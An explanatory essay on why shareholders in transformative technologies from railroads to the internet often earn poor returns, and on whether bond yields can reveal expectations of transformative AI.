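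Shares in newly listed companies of all kinds have mostly earned poor returns. Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter found in 1995 that American companies that went public between 1970 and 1990 returned 5% a year over the next five years, compared with 12% for established companies of the same size. At those rates, $100 grows to $128 instead of $176. Alon Brav and Paul Gompers later found that small companies with expensive shares did about as badly even when they had not recently gone public, so high share prices may explain the poor returns better than recent listing does.

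### How dates and indices change the answer

The railroad result starts in 1900, just after the bankruptcies of the 1890s, so it leaves out losses that a record starting in 1880 would include. British railways had avoided a similar wave of bankruptcies, and their shares returned little or nothing after inflation between 1898 and 1913.

Even the return on a single railroad depends on whether investors are assumed to keep the shares it spins off. The Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe gave its shareholders shares in separate companies that held its land, oil and gas. According to Siegel and Schwartz, investors who kept those shares earned 11.4% a year from 1957 to 2003, while those who sold them and bought more of the railroad earned 13.4%.

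Siegel and Schwartz mainly examined whether new companies raise an index's return. Standard & Poor's chose its first 500 companies in March 1957 and had added 917 others by the end of 2003. An investor who bought the original companies and never sold, keeping any shares received through mergers and spin-offs, earned 11.40% a year, against 10.85% for the updated index. After almost 47 years, that investor had about 26% more money than one who held the updated index.

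One reason is that companies tend to join the index after their prices have soared. Standard & Poor's added 36 technology companies in 1999 and 2000. The 1999 additions later lagged the technology sector by 4% a year, and the 2000 additions by 12%.

If the study had ended in December 1999, though, the newcomers would have come out ahead. The original companies' lead had reached 30% in the late 1980s but had vanished by then, and the crash restored it. Siegel and Schwartz's study ends a year after the technology crash ended, while the yearbook's 29 years end after a long technology boom, so neither period gives a typical return on new technology.

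Records that leave out failed companies also distort the figures. Older records suggested that American shares nearly always beat bonds over long periods. McCaffrey's *Stocks for the Long Run?* describes Edward McQuarrie's work on fuller records, in which shares did not consistently beat bonds for much of the 1800s and early 1900s.

The mixed results show that a technology's value to the economy can be very different from its value to shareholders, but they don't support a simple rule that new industries are bad investments. Economists have measured several causes of the difference.

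### Customers receive most of the gains

When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as profit only until competitors copy the method. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much innovators keep. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are profits from innovation above the normal return on the money invested.

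If innovators kept a large part of the gains, profit margins across the economy should be clearly wider when productivity is growing quickly. Nordhaus compared the two for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001 and found only a weak effect, which implied that innovators kept roughly 7% of the benefit in the first year. Nordhaus assumed that this share then shrinks by 20% a year, based on how quickly owners let patents lapse.

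Suppose an innovation is worth $100 million to society in its first year, and the benefit grows by 3% a year along with the economy. At a discount rate of 10%, all the benefits together are worth:

100 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) = $1,429 million

The innovator starts with $7 million a year and loses a fifth of its share annually, so its extra profits are worth:

7 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20) = $26 million

That is 1.8% of the total. The same calculation gives Nordhaus's own figure of 2.2% if the first-year share is 8.3%, the average of the study's eight estimates. The full range is 1.3% to 3.3%. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the work to major industries and reached the same conclusion.

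The 2.2% excludes the normal return on capital, so it means that shareholders in innovative firms, as a group, earn little more than other shareholders. The estimate that British railways' owners and lenders received 18% of the benefit includes the normal return, so the two figures are not comparable.

The weakest part of the estimate is the 20% rate, which Nordhaus took from other research after failing to get sensible results from the profit data. The rate also varies between industries. Drug companies keep a good part of the gains while their patents last, whereas farming has had rapid productivity growth without high profits. The data end in 2001, before companies such as Google showed that an internet business could earn very high profits for decades.

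Nordhaus applied the estimate to the dot-com boom. He supposed that the "new economy" of computers, software and communications was 5% of American output and that its productivity suddenly began growing by 15% a year. If its owners kept most of the resulting gains, their companies would be worth an extra $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise in their market value between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7%, the extra value would be only $410 billion. (The $5.8 trillion figure is rough because the paper gives the owners' share as 90% in the text and as half in a footnote.) Under these assumptions, investors could have predicted the productivity growth correctly and still overvalued the resulting profits fourteenfold.

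### More shares, not richer shareholders

An industry can also grow without its existing shareholders gaining, when new shareholders fund the growth. If a railroad doubles its number of shares to pay for doubling its track, its profit may double, but the profit per share stays the same. If the new shares sold at a fair price, the original owners have lost nothing, since they own a smaller part of a larger company.

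Bernstein and Arnott (2003) found in *Earnings Growth* that share prices and dividends grew 2% a year more slowly than the economy during the twentieth century, because new enterprises contributed part of the economy's growth. Over a hundred years, that gap compounds to a factor of about seven.

The gap also appears within the stock market. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) reports that total American dividends have grown about 2% a year faster than the dividends on one share of the S&P 500, largely because new companies keep entering the index. Suppose all listed companies paid $100 million in dividends last year and $105 million this year, including $2 million from companies that listed in between. An investor who owned 1% of the market last year received $1 million then and $1.03 million this year. To get $1.05 million, the investor would have had to pay for 1%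 of the new companies.

Siegel and Schwartz's figures for sectors of the S&P 500 show how loosely growth and returns are connected:

| Sector | Share of index, 1957 | Share of index, 2003 | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 0.8% | 20.6% | 10.6% |
| Information technology | 3.0% | 17.7% | 11.4% |
| Health care | 1.2% | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| Energy | 21.6% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Materials | 26.1% | 3.0% | 8.2% |
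| Whole index | 100% | 100% | 10.85% |

Technology's share of the index grew almost sixfold and energy's fell by almost three quarters, yet shareholders in the two sectors earned nearly the same return. Part of the growth in the financial sector's share came from a decision in 1976 to add forty financial companies to the index, which did not itself raise shareholders' returns. Across all ten sectors, changes in index share accounted for less than a third of the variation in returns.

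### IBM and Standard Oil

A high starting price can cancel out the benefit of later growth. The Wharton finance professor Jeremy Siegel illustrated this by comparing shares bought in 1950 in IBM, which would soon dominate computing, and in Standard Oil of New Jersey, now ExxonMobil. Knowledge at Wharton reports their prices and returns up to 2003, and The Investments Blog's *The Growth Trap* (2014) gives the growth rates.

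| Yearly average, 1950–2003 | IBM | Standard Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Price divided by earnings | 26.8 | 13.0 |
| Growth in earnings per share | 10.94% | 7.47% |
| Rise in price relative to earnings | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Dividend yield | 2.18% | 5.19% |
| Total return | 13.83% | 14.42% |

The third row follows from the others, because growth, the change in valuation and the dividend yield multiply together to give the total return. For IBM, 1.1094 × 1.0042 × 1.0218 = 1.1383.

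IBM's share price rose about 306-fold and Standard Oil's about 86-fold. But Standard Oil paid more than twice as much in dividends for each dollar of share value. By 2003, shareholders who used their dividends to buy more shares owned almost 15 shares of Standard Oil for each one they had started with, compared with about three for IBM. An investment of $1,000 had grown to $1.26 million in Standard Oil and about $960,000 in IBM.

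Siegel calls paying too much for growth the "growth trap". Comparing IBM with Standard Oil supports his idea, but less strongly than the totals suggest. If both companies' price-earnings ratios had stayed constant, IBM would have returned about 13.4% a year and Standard Oil 13.0%. IBM's high price offset nearly all the benefit of its faster growth, and Standard Oil returned more because investors gradually became willing to pay more for oil earnings.

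Investors were also right to pay more per dollar of earnings for IBM than for Standard Oil. By the same arithmetic, IBM shares would have matched Standard Oil's return at an average of about 21.5 times earnings, far above Standard Oil's 13. Investors overpaid by about a quarter, but IBM still beat the market between 1957 and 2003.

Standard Oil also beat IBM over other periods. Siegel and Schwartz find that it returned 12.55% a year from March 1957, against 11.94% for IBM, and Total Real Returns gives 9.68% and 7.80% from June 1972 to April 2026. These periods overlap, however, and one pair of companies proves little. Across the S&P 500, Siegel found that the cheapest shares relative to earnings returned almost 3% a year more than the index, while the most expensive returned 2% less. Since about 2007, cheap American shares have often lagged expensive ones, so investors do not always pay too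 much for growth.

### When new firms take business from old ones

New companies add to the economy, but they also take customers from existing firms. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) call the danger to investors displacement risk. In their model, new generations bring innovations that raise total output but reduce existing firms' profits and make older workers' skills less valuable. Owning part of the future firms would help insure older investors against these losses, but they can't buy shares from founders who may not have been born yet.

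As Greenwood and Jovanovic argue, a new technology can make shareholders in existing firms poorer while the economy grows.

A steady loss of this kind would only lower expected dividend growth. The risk comes from not knowing when a large wave of new firms will arrive, and investors want a higher return for bearing it. In *Drifting apart*, Gârleanu and colleagues measured displacement through changes in the gap between total dividends and dividends per share. They estimate that about a third of the extra return on American shares over safe assets between 1966 and 2012 compensated investors for this risk.

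That can greatly reduce share prices. If the extra return is 6% a year, a third of it is two percentage points. In the formula P = D/(k − g), raising k − g by that much, from 2% to 4%, halves the price of a share. Investors who took a coming technology very seriously might therefore pay less for the stock market as a whole.

Investors might pay more for shares that do well when new firms displace old ones, because these shares act as insurance. The same study finds that the shares that do best in those periods returned about 3.5% a year less than the shares that do worst. Part of the low return on fashionable technology shares could therefore be an insurance premium that buyers knowingly paid. However, the statistical evidence is borderline, and few buyers of internet shares in 1999 talked as if they were buying insurance.

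Investors also struggle to find good insurance against new firms displacing the companies they own. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2025) extends the theory to funds that invest in private companies. In its model, a handful of innovators receive almost all the gains and each fund owns only some of the new firms, so an investor can put money into start-ups and still miss the few that displace companies in the rest of the portfolio.

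### Fast growth and poor returns across countries

If these effects are strong, shareholders in fast-growing countries won't necessarily earn more than those elsewhere. Ritter compared sixteen countries from 1900 to 2002 and found that those with faster growth in output per person had, if anything, lower returns on shares after inflation. The correlation was −0.37, but with only sixteen countries, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about one time in six.

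Japan grew fastest, at 2.9% a year, but its shares returned 4.1%, less than the 6.7% returned by shares in South Africa, which grew slowest, at 0.9%. Japanese dividends per share fell by 3.3% a year over the twentieth century, while the average Japanese person became many times richer.

War probably explains some of this. Shareholders in Japan, Germany and Italy lost heavily in the 1940s, and those countries then grew quickly as they rebuilt. Ritter's correlations for 1970–2002, after the world wars, are close to zero. Alpha Architect's *Is Economic Growth Good for Investors?* (2014) reproduces the summary of a later study that found stronger correlations of −0.39 for developed countries from 1900 to 2011 and −0.41 for emerging markets from 1988 to 2011.

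Ritter explains the returns by a combination of new share issues, competition and high starting prices, and adds that managers may keep profits from outside shareholders. Siegel's example of high starting prices is China, where $1,000 invested in shares in 1992 had shrunk to $320 by the end of 2003, despite one of the fastest economic expansions in history. The same sum invested in Brazil, which investors had shunned, grew to $4,781.

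Share prices respond to growth within a country. The CFA Institute finds that American growth and share returns moved together for most of the period since 1900, and Dimson and colleagues also report higher real returns when growth is higher. Ritter accepts that recessions hurt shares and recoveries help them. An unexpected improvement in growth can raise prices at once, and people who buy after that earn an ordinary return however long the growth lasts.

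Low returns in a fast-growing country can therefore mean either that investors expected the growth and paid for it in advance, or that they were surprised by growth that brought shareholders no profit. Telling these apart requires knowing the starting price as well as the return.

### Little profit or little change?

The starting price is itself hard to interpret, because it depends on how much investors expect a technology to be worth and on how much of that value they expect to receive:

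value of today's shares = total benefit × fraction that today's shareholders keep

Suppose an industry's shares are worth $1 trillion, ignoring its other assets. Investors may expect benefits with a present value of $5 trillion and hope to keep 20%, or expect benefits of $50 trillion and hope to keep 2%. The share price is the same in both cases, although the expected benefits are ten times as large in the second.

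A low price may therefore mean that investors expect little profit rather than little change. *The Economist* took this view of electric lighting in 1882.

Any low share price could be explained after the fact by saying that shareholders will keep only a small fraction of the technology's value, so this explanation needs separate evidence about that fraction. Patents, high barriers to entry and lasting profit margins all suggest a larger fraction. If an industry has these advantages and its shares are still cheap, investors' doubt about the technology itself becomes a more likely explanation. High prices are also ambiguous, since investors may expect a modest invention to earn its owners a secure monopoly.

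## Whether booms and busts are forecasting errors

Prices can soar and collapse even when investors make good use of everything they know, so a crash does not prove that the earlier price was too high. Investors may still be learning how fast a company will grow, or a technology may become so widely used that its risks affect the whole economy. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi developed both explanations, but many historians and other economists think most booms involve plain mistakes.

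### Why uncertainty about growth raises a price

Under the formula P = D/(k − g), a share that will pay a dividend (D) of $1 next year is worth $20 if investors discount at 10% (k) and know that dividends will grow by 5% a year (g). If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share will be worth either $12.50 or $50, which averages $31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but the price is 56% higher because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. If investors later learn that growth will be 5%, the price falls by 36%, even though their average growth forecast has not changed.

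Pástor and Veronesi (2006), in *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, calculated how much uncertainty about future profits would justify the index's peak. They found that amount plausible, partly because it would also explain why the shares' prices swung so much, and cautiously concluded that there was not necessarily a bubble. But changes in investors' mood would also make prices swing, and they inferred the uncertainty from the same prices it was meant to explain. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the uncertainty argument to AI and concludes that AI shares will become cheaper relative to earnings as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer.

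### How success can lower share prices

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) added a reason for prices to fall when a technology succeeds. In their model, a new technology could raise or lower productivity, and investors initially expect it to do neither. Converting the whole economy at once would be too risky, so a small new industry tries the technology first while everyone observes the results.

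Shares in the new industry start out expensive because its growth is so uncertain. Investors demand little extra return for this risk, which economists call idiosyncratic, because the industry is too small for its failure to hurt them much.

Good results then raise expected profits, and the shares go up. They also make the rest of the economy more likely to adopt the technology, a step it cannot reverse. With the paper's baseline numbers, the economy adopts only if the technology seems likely to raise the yearly return on capital, initially about 12%, by at least roughly 3.9 percentage points. Of this, 0.6 points cover the cost of conversion, and the other 3.3 compensate people for the risk that they have misjudged the technology.

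As adoption becomes likely, that risk becomes systematic, meaning that a disappointment would reduce nearly everyone's wealth. Investors therefore discount all companies' profits more heavily, especially those of the new industry. Suppose good news lifts expected dividend growth from 4% to 5% while the discount rate is 8%. The share price rises from 25 to 33 times next year's dividend. If adoption then raises the discount rate to 10%, the price drops to 20 times the dividend, even though investors still expect 5% growth.

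The fall can be much steeper in the model itself. With the baseline numbers and the same forecast of productivity, the new industry's shares are worth about 80% less if the economy narrowly adopts the technology than if it narrowly rejects it. People adopt it even though their shares are worth less today, because they expect to end up richer.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 possible histories of a new technology that starts with only about a 2% chance of adoption. In the histories that ended in adoption, the new industry's shares typically boomed and then slumped. In the others, the shares only became slightly cheaper over time relative to the companies' capital. Across all 50,000, investors earned on average the return they had expected, so the crashes were not predictable. A historian who studies railways and the internet but ignores airships, which never became a major form of transport,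 is looking only at the rare histories in which the boom and slump appear.

In the main version of Pástor and Veronesi's model, the decision whether to adopt the technology comes on a fixed date. When they made the date a choice too, the boom and bust became slightly weaker. They report this only for histories in which adoption happened close to the original date, so the check is limited.

### Tests on railroads and the internet

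The model predicts that the new industry's beta, which measures how far its shares tend to move when other shares move by 1%, will rise before adoption. Prices should also become more volatile, hit bottom around the time of adoption, and fall further in the new industry than elsewhere. Productivity should improve afterwards. Pástor and Veronesi looked for these signs in the Nasdaq index and in American railroad shares between 1830 and 1861. The table gives volatility as the annualized standard deviation of returns.

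| Measure | Internet | Railroads |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of the new industry | 1.0 in 1997, 2.0 in mid-2002 | About 0.2 in 1850, 1.8 in 1856 |
| Volatility of the new industry's shares | 11% in 1995, 47% in early 2002 | 33.5% in 1857 |
| Volatility of other shares | 8% in 1995, 21% in late 2002 | 23.1% in 1857 |
| Fall in the new industry's share prices | 78%, March 2000 to October 2002 | 58%, June 1853 to October 1857 |
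| Fall in other share prices over the same period | Much smaller | 34% |
| Productivity afterwards | Growth rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 | Output per farm worker rose more in the 1860s than in any other decade of the century |

Pástor and Veronesi conclude that the American economy had adopted railroads by about 1857 and the internet by 2002. Their model also roughly matches the size of the Nasdaq crash. Over 2.7 years, the index fell from 8.5 to 3.2 times the companies' book value (their assets minus debts, as recorded in their accounts), a drop of 5.3. The model produces a drop of 4.5 over the same period, although Pástor and Veronesi had shortened its timetable because the internet spread quickly.

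The railroad evidence is thinner. Pástor and Veronesi have usable monthly returns for at most five railroads at any time before 1848, and each estimate of beta rests on 36 months. Railroad prices drifted down over most of the period, partly because the index leaves out dividends, so the data test the predicted bust better than the boom. A banking panic also broke out in 1857. They reply that share prices began falling before the panic and that risky companies were paying unusually high interest compared with safe ones, a sign that investors wanted more compensation for risk. But lenders would also have charged risky companies more if they expected many railroads to default.

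### The case that booms are mistakes

The opposing view is that some buyers expect recent gains to continue. If a share has just risen 20%, from $83 to $100, they expect it to rise another 20%. A buyer who expects a price of $120 next year and wants a return of 10% will pay $109 today. That purchase pushes the price up again, and the next buyer has an even better record to extrapolate. Short sellers could stop this, but they learned in the dot-com boom that betting against a rising share is dangerous even when it is plainly overpriced.

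Robert Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* (2000) added the role of stories to this account of feedback. Rising prices attract journalists, whose reports attract new buyers, and people justify the prices with a story about a new era in which the old measures of value no longer apply. A 2021 article in *Financial History* notes that technology suits such stories because it is exciting and investors have little information for valuing the shares.

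William Quinn and John Turner's *Boom and Bust* (2020) compares a bubble to a fire. Assets that are easy to buy and sell are the oxygen, money and credit are the fuel, and speculation, meaning buying to resell at a higher price, is the heat. The spark is either a new technology or a government policy. This framework helps explain why even a modest invention can start a mania. After the pneumatic tyre made cycling comfortable, shares in British bicycle companies more than tripled in the first months of 1896, then lost most of their value by the end of 1898. The framework is less useful for judging whether prices are reasonable, because cheap credit and easy trading can also accompany a sensible boom.

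Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), describes a sequence that has repeated about every fifty years since the 1770s. Financiers become excited about a new technology and build too much of its infrastructure. After a crash, industry learns to use what they built, and the gains spread through the economy. Perez chose her five revolutions in hindsight, and all of them were successes. The order of events also cannot show whether investors were foolish, because in Pástor and Veronesi's model rational investors suffer a crash before the broad gains arrive. The 1920s fit the sequence poorly if electricity was the decade's most important technology, since American factories gained a great deal from electric motors before the crash of 1929.

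### Important technologies without manias

Learning what causes manias also requires studying technologies that never had one. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. They found a boom and bust in radio shares and milder ones in television and the telephone. Insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children, but they found no speculation in it. Polyester and the laser had no boom and bust either.

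Alina Sorescu and three co-authors tested for bubbles in the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and identified them in about 73% of cases. The proportion for all important technologies is probably lower, because many had no listed company whose shares could boom.

According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, a bubble is more likely when nobody knows how companies will make money from a technology, or which ones will. Investors must also be able to buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on that technology. A good story about the technology makes a bubble more likely, especially if a dramatic event draws attention to it. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927, for example, preceded 127 share issues by aviation companies. An influx of inexperienced investors also makes a bubble more likely, particularly if they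 can see for themselves that the invention is useful.

A speculative boom in shares requires a market where investors can readily trade them. Brush's arc lamps amazed crowds in Cleveland in 1879 and later in London, but only London had a boom. Cleveland's leading businessmen financed the local Brush company privately, and its shares rarely changed hands. London's exchange listed small companies and settled trades only every two weeks, so speculators could buy shares they could not afford and sell them before payment was due. The lack of a boom in Cleveland does not show that its investors were wiser, since the company's shares traded too rarely to have a daily price that optimism could raise.

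Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if inexperienced investors were entering the market and a recognisable story was circulating, so their finding that bubbles occur alongside novice investors and stories is partly true by definition. These features are better evidence about which technologies have a boom and bust of any kind. They are still imperfect guides, because Goldfarb and Kirsch also list technologies that should have produced a bubble according to their theory but did not.

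It is hard to tell whether the telephone produced a bubble, and Goldfarb and Kirsch leave the question open. In 1879, $100 shares in Alexander Graham Bell's company sold for $50. Within months, after its rival Western Union had agreed to stay out of the telephone business, the last shares of the issue sold for $600. A successor company's shares rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883 and were back at $150 by the summer of 1884, while lawsuits threatened Bell's patents. After the Supreme Court upheld the patents, the price recovered to between $200 and $230. Every large move has a plausible explanation in the news, as it should if investors were learning, but such explanations can usually be found afterwards.

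Investors have also rushed into technologies that disappointed. Shares in Ballard Power Systems, a Canadian maker of hydrogen fuel cells, passed $100 in 2000, when investors hoped the cells would replace petrol engines. In 2012 the shares sold for less than $1, and fuel-cell cars are still rare.

### How often industries crash after doubling

To avoid hand-picking famous booms, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, searched American share prices since 1926 for every industry that had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, of which 21 crashed, meaning that the industry's shares fell by at least 40% from some point in the next two years. They then repeated the search in other countries, using data since 1985.

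| Return over the past two years, both in total and above the market's | Chance of a crash, American industries | Chance of a crash, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% (21 of 40) | 50% (53 of 107) |
| At least 150% | 80% (12 of 15) | 67% (34 of 51) |

These odds are much worse than Goetzmann's for whole national markets, where prices halved within five years after about one boom in ten. Industries are more volatile than whole markets, and a 40% fall from a later peak is more likely than a 50% fall from the price at the end of the boom.

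No crash followed 19 of the 40 doublings in an industry's share prices, so treating a doubling as a warning gives many false alarms. Healthcare shares that had doubled by April 1978 rose another 70% in the next two years, and software shares that had doubled by August 1978 rose another 128%. Waiting for a rise of 150% cuts the false alarms to three, but it also cuts the number of crashes caught from 21 to 12. Both rules miss most crashes. An American industry has a 14% chance of a crash in any two-year period, so the data must contain hundreds of periods with a crash, and only 21 of the crashes followed a doubling.

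Even the correct warnings usually came early. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices peaked an average of six months after the industry first qualified, and rose another 30% in the meantime.

Many of the forty industries, such as restaurants, coal and tobacco, had little to do with new technology. On a rough count, sixteen were in fields where technology was changing quickly: cars, chemicals, electrical equipment, electric utilities, aircraft, drugs, computers, electronics and measuring instruments. Eight of these sixteen crashed, which is about the same rate as for all forty. But all eight crashed during the market-wide crashes that began in 1929 and 2000, so the American record contains only about two independent crashes of technology booms.

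### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Later returns are the most direct test. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors always expect new-technology shares to earn more than safe bonds, and the returns look bad only because we look back at technologies that succeeded. Greenwood and colleagues chose industries by their past returns, whether or not a technology succeeded, so this hindsight cannot explain their results. American industries whose shares had doubled in value went on to earn an average of 10 percentage points less than Treasury bills over two years. After a rise of 150%, the shortfall was 28 points in the United States and 23 points abroad. These results favour overpricing, though not strongly, because the 28-point shortfall comes from only 15 cases and is only marginally statistically significant.

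The warning signs that Greenwood and colleagues identified also fit the rational explanation poorly. Crashes were more likely when volatility had been rising, companies had been selling new shares, younger companies had risen most and the price rise had been speeding up. Rising volatility predicted lower returns, but in Pástor and Veronesi's model it should come with higher expected returns, because investors want compensation for the growing risk. Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven possible predictors, so some could have appeared to work by luck, but rising volatility remained significant after they corrected for this.

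Pástor and Veronesi's best evidence is the rise in the Nasdaq's beta, which theories of investor psychology usually do not predict. But they calculated each beta from the previous two years of returns, so the peak in mid-2002 reflects a period when the crash was well under way. Risk may have risen first and pushed prices down, as in their model, or the crash may have made technology shares move more closely with the rest of the market.

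Sreedhar Bharath and Siva Viswanathan examined the mechanism more directly by following 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites between 1995 and 2004. Companies that launched sites before March 2000 took on more idiosyncratic risk, while those that launched them later took on more systematic risk. The model predicts this order, but the crash also began in March 2000, so the two causes are again hard to separate.

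Surveys can show what investors expected. If prices were high in a boom because investors were content with low returns, they should have said they expected low returns. Greenwood and Shleifer reported in 2014 that investors in six American surveys instead expected higher returns after prices had risen. This is good evidence that investors extrapolate from past price rises, though it concerns the market as a whole rather than new industries.

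For a few booms, historians can also compare prices with facts that investors could have looked up. The British railway mania and the telecom boom both continued after published figures had undermined the forecasts behind them. The investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model would have used those figures. Pástor and Veronesi concede that the model cannot explain why companies laid so much unused fibre in the 1990s, and that irrationality may have contributed to both the overbuilding and the share prices.

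If the rational explanation is right, shares of companies behind technologies that never spread should show no boom and bust on average, only a slow fall in price relative to the companies' capital. Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample is a poor test of this because they chose innovations for their importance. Ballard's collapse doesn't settle the question either, because the model allows a technology to produce good early results, attract investors and then disappoint them. A proper test would need share prices for companies behind many technologies that investors once took seriously, including those now mostly forgotten.

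## What the record implies for reading AI timelines from prices

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether it made the world economy grow by at least 30% a year or killed everybody. Rates were not that high, so either transformative AI is probably decades away or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

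In the past, stock investors noticed most of the important technologies early, which makes it less likely that today's investors have overlooked AI. But bond yields never clearly rose before growth accelerated, and most accelerations were too small to show whether yields would respond to a large one.

### How much a chance of transformative AI should add to yields

The Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 31% if growth of 30% is certain. Since nobody is certain, Chow and colleagues also calculated the real rate under different probabilities. In their model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, and the real rate is 2.8% if there is no prospect of transformative AI. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth.

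| Chance of transformative AI, as seen from early 2023 | Rise in the thirty-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032, and the same yearly chance afterwards | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027, and the same yearly chance afterwards | 13.0 |

One can roughly reproduce these figures by multiplying a bond's ordinary price by the chance that AI has not arrived when the payment falls due. This works because investors care little about payments they would receive after either explosive growth or extinction. After ten years of 30% growth, people consume about fourteen times as much, so with θ = 1 an extra pound is worth a fourteenth as much to them. After extinction it is worth nothing. At an ordinary yield of 2%, a bond paying £100 in thirty years would sell for about £55. A 50% chance of AI by then cuts the price to about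 £28 and raises the yield to 4.4%, while a 10% chance raises the yield to only about 2.4%.

The shortcut also explains why the two largest figures in the table are so large. Both are calculated as if the yearly chance never falls, so a 50% chance within ten years grows to 88% within thirty. Some people think AI will either transform the economy in the next decade or run into a lasting obstacle. If they give each outcome a 50% chance, they should expect only about 2.4 extra points on the thirty-year yield. The ten-year yield is a better test of their view, since it should rise by about 4 points.

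Turning a yield into a probability also requires an estimate of what the yield would be without AI. An error of one percentage point in the estimated thirty-year rate changes the implied chance of arrival within thirty years by more than a quarter. The thirty-year real rate in the United States was about 2.95% in September 2026. If the rate without AI would be 2.8%, as in the model, that leaves almost nothing to attribute to AI. If it would be 1.6%, the actual rate at the end of 2022, and AI caused the whole rise since then, the yield allows a chance of a little over 20% within about twenty years. Starting instead from the −0.4% rate at the beginning of 2022, it allows a chance of almost one half. Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes of the rise during 2022, but no one has measured the contribution of each.

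Halperin now makes the claim in a limited form. In March 2026, when the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, he said on the Mercatus Center's podcast that it was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought markets were giving little weight to 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and maybe the next twenty. Growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates. He also found it plausible that AI would first bring a boom like that of the late 1990s, and much faster growth a couple of decades later.

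### Why today's bond market may do better than earlier ones

The best reason to trust bond yields now is that transformative AI could raise growth far more than earlier accelerations did. Britain's growth rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the 1820s, and even Japan's post-war miracle added only about 7. A jump to 30% a year would add about 28. War, gold discoveries and errors in measuring inflation could hide the effect of Britain's acceleration on yields, but not a real interest rate of 15% or 20%.

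This argument is strong against anyone who is nearly certain that transformative AI is close. It is much weaker against someone who gives it a 10% chance within twenty years, because the predicted rise in yields is then half a point, no bigger than the effects that historians have failed to find in old bond prices. Yields can therefore rule out a consensus that transformative AI is close more easily than the possibility that it is.

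Today's markets are also far more open. Usury laws kept British manufacturers from bidding for landowners' savings, and the Japanese government controlled interest rates during the country's fastest growth. A technology company can now borrow from the same people who buy government bonds. Halperin mentioned Meta's sale of about $27 billion in bonds and thought such borrowing was probably already raising interest rates.

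Well-informed investors can move prices in an open market, but they may not try. American shares traded freely in 1999, yet fund managers who bet against the internet boom lost clients before they were proved right. A bet on interest rates twenty years ahead would require even more patience. Investors who expect transformative AI soon may also gain little from betting on it, since their winnings could arrive when money hardly matters. Chow and colleagues reply that the bet would pay off as soon as other investors changed their minds.

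Inflation-linked bonds remove one of the historian's worst problems, which is having to guess how much inflation investors expected. Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, reports that an ordinary ten-year Treasury bond yielded 5.08% on 3 December 2026 and an inflation-linked one 2.95%. Consumer prices had risen by 4.1% over the year to October. A historian who had only the ordinary bond's yield, and assumed that investors expected inflation to continue at that rate, would have put the real interest rate at about 1%, almost two percentage points too low.

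These bonds measure the real rate well, but they cannot separate the effect of AI from that of government deficits or central-bank policy.

### What past failures reveal

Yields' failure to anticipate past technologies is a reason to distrust them only to the extent that yields would have moved if investors had seen those technologies coming. Before 1820, even perfect foresight would hardly have moved consol yields, so their flatness is almost no evidence of what investors expected.

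The decades after 1830 are slightly more informative. Suppose interest rates had a 40% chance of rising visibly in those years if the bond market was far-sighted, and a 10% chance of doing so by accident if it was short-sighted. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after seeing no such rise, lower the probability that the market was far-sighted from 50% to 40%. The accelerations in growth that should have produced a large rise, in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, happened while interest rates were controlled. Nobody has seen how a free bond market behaves before growth speeds up by many percentage points, so past failures are weak evidence that it would miss such a change.

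The reasons for those failures may matter more than the failures themselves, because some could apply again. One is that informed people, including Malthus and Ricardo, did not expect sustained growth. Most economists today doubt that AI will bring explosive growth. Chow and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, while the median economist expected it after 2070. In a survey of European economists, 36% thought AI would leave global growth unchanged over the next decade. The other 64% chose a rise to between 4% and 6%, though many of them added that they expected growth below that range. If bond investors take their views from economists, low yields reflect the economists' doubts and add little independent evidence.

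Another reason is that the people who bought bonds were not the people who gained from industry. Chow and colleagues argue that this should matter little for AI, because the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices. Even if only a small elite expects to become very rich, its members will want to save less, which will raise interest rates.

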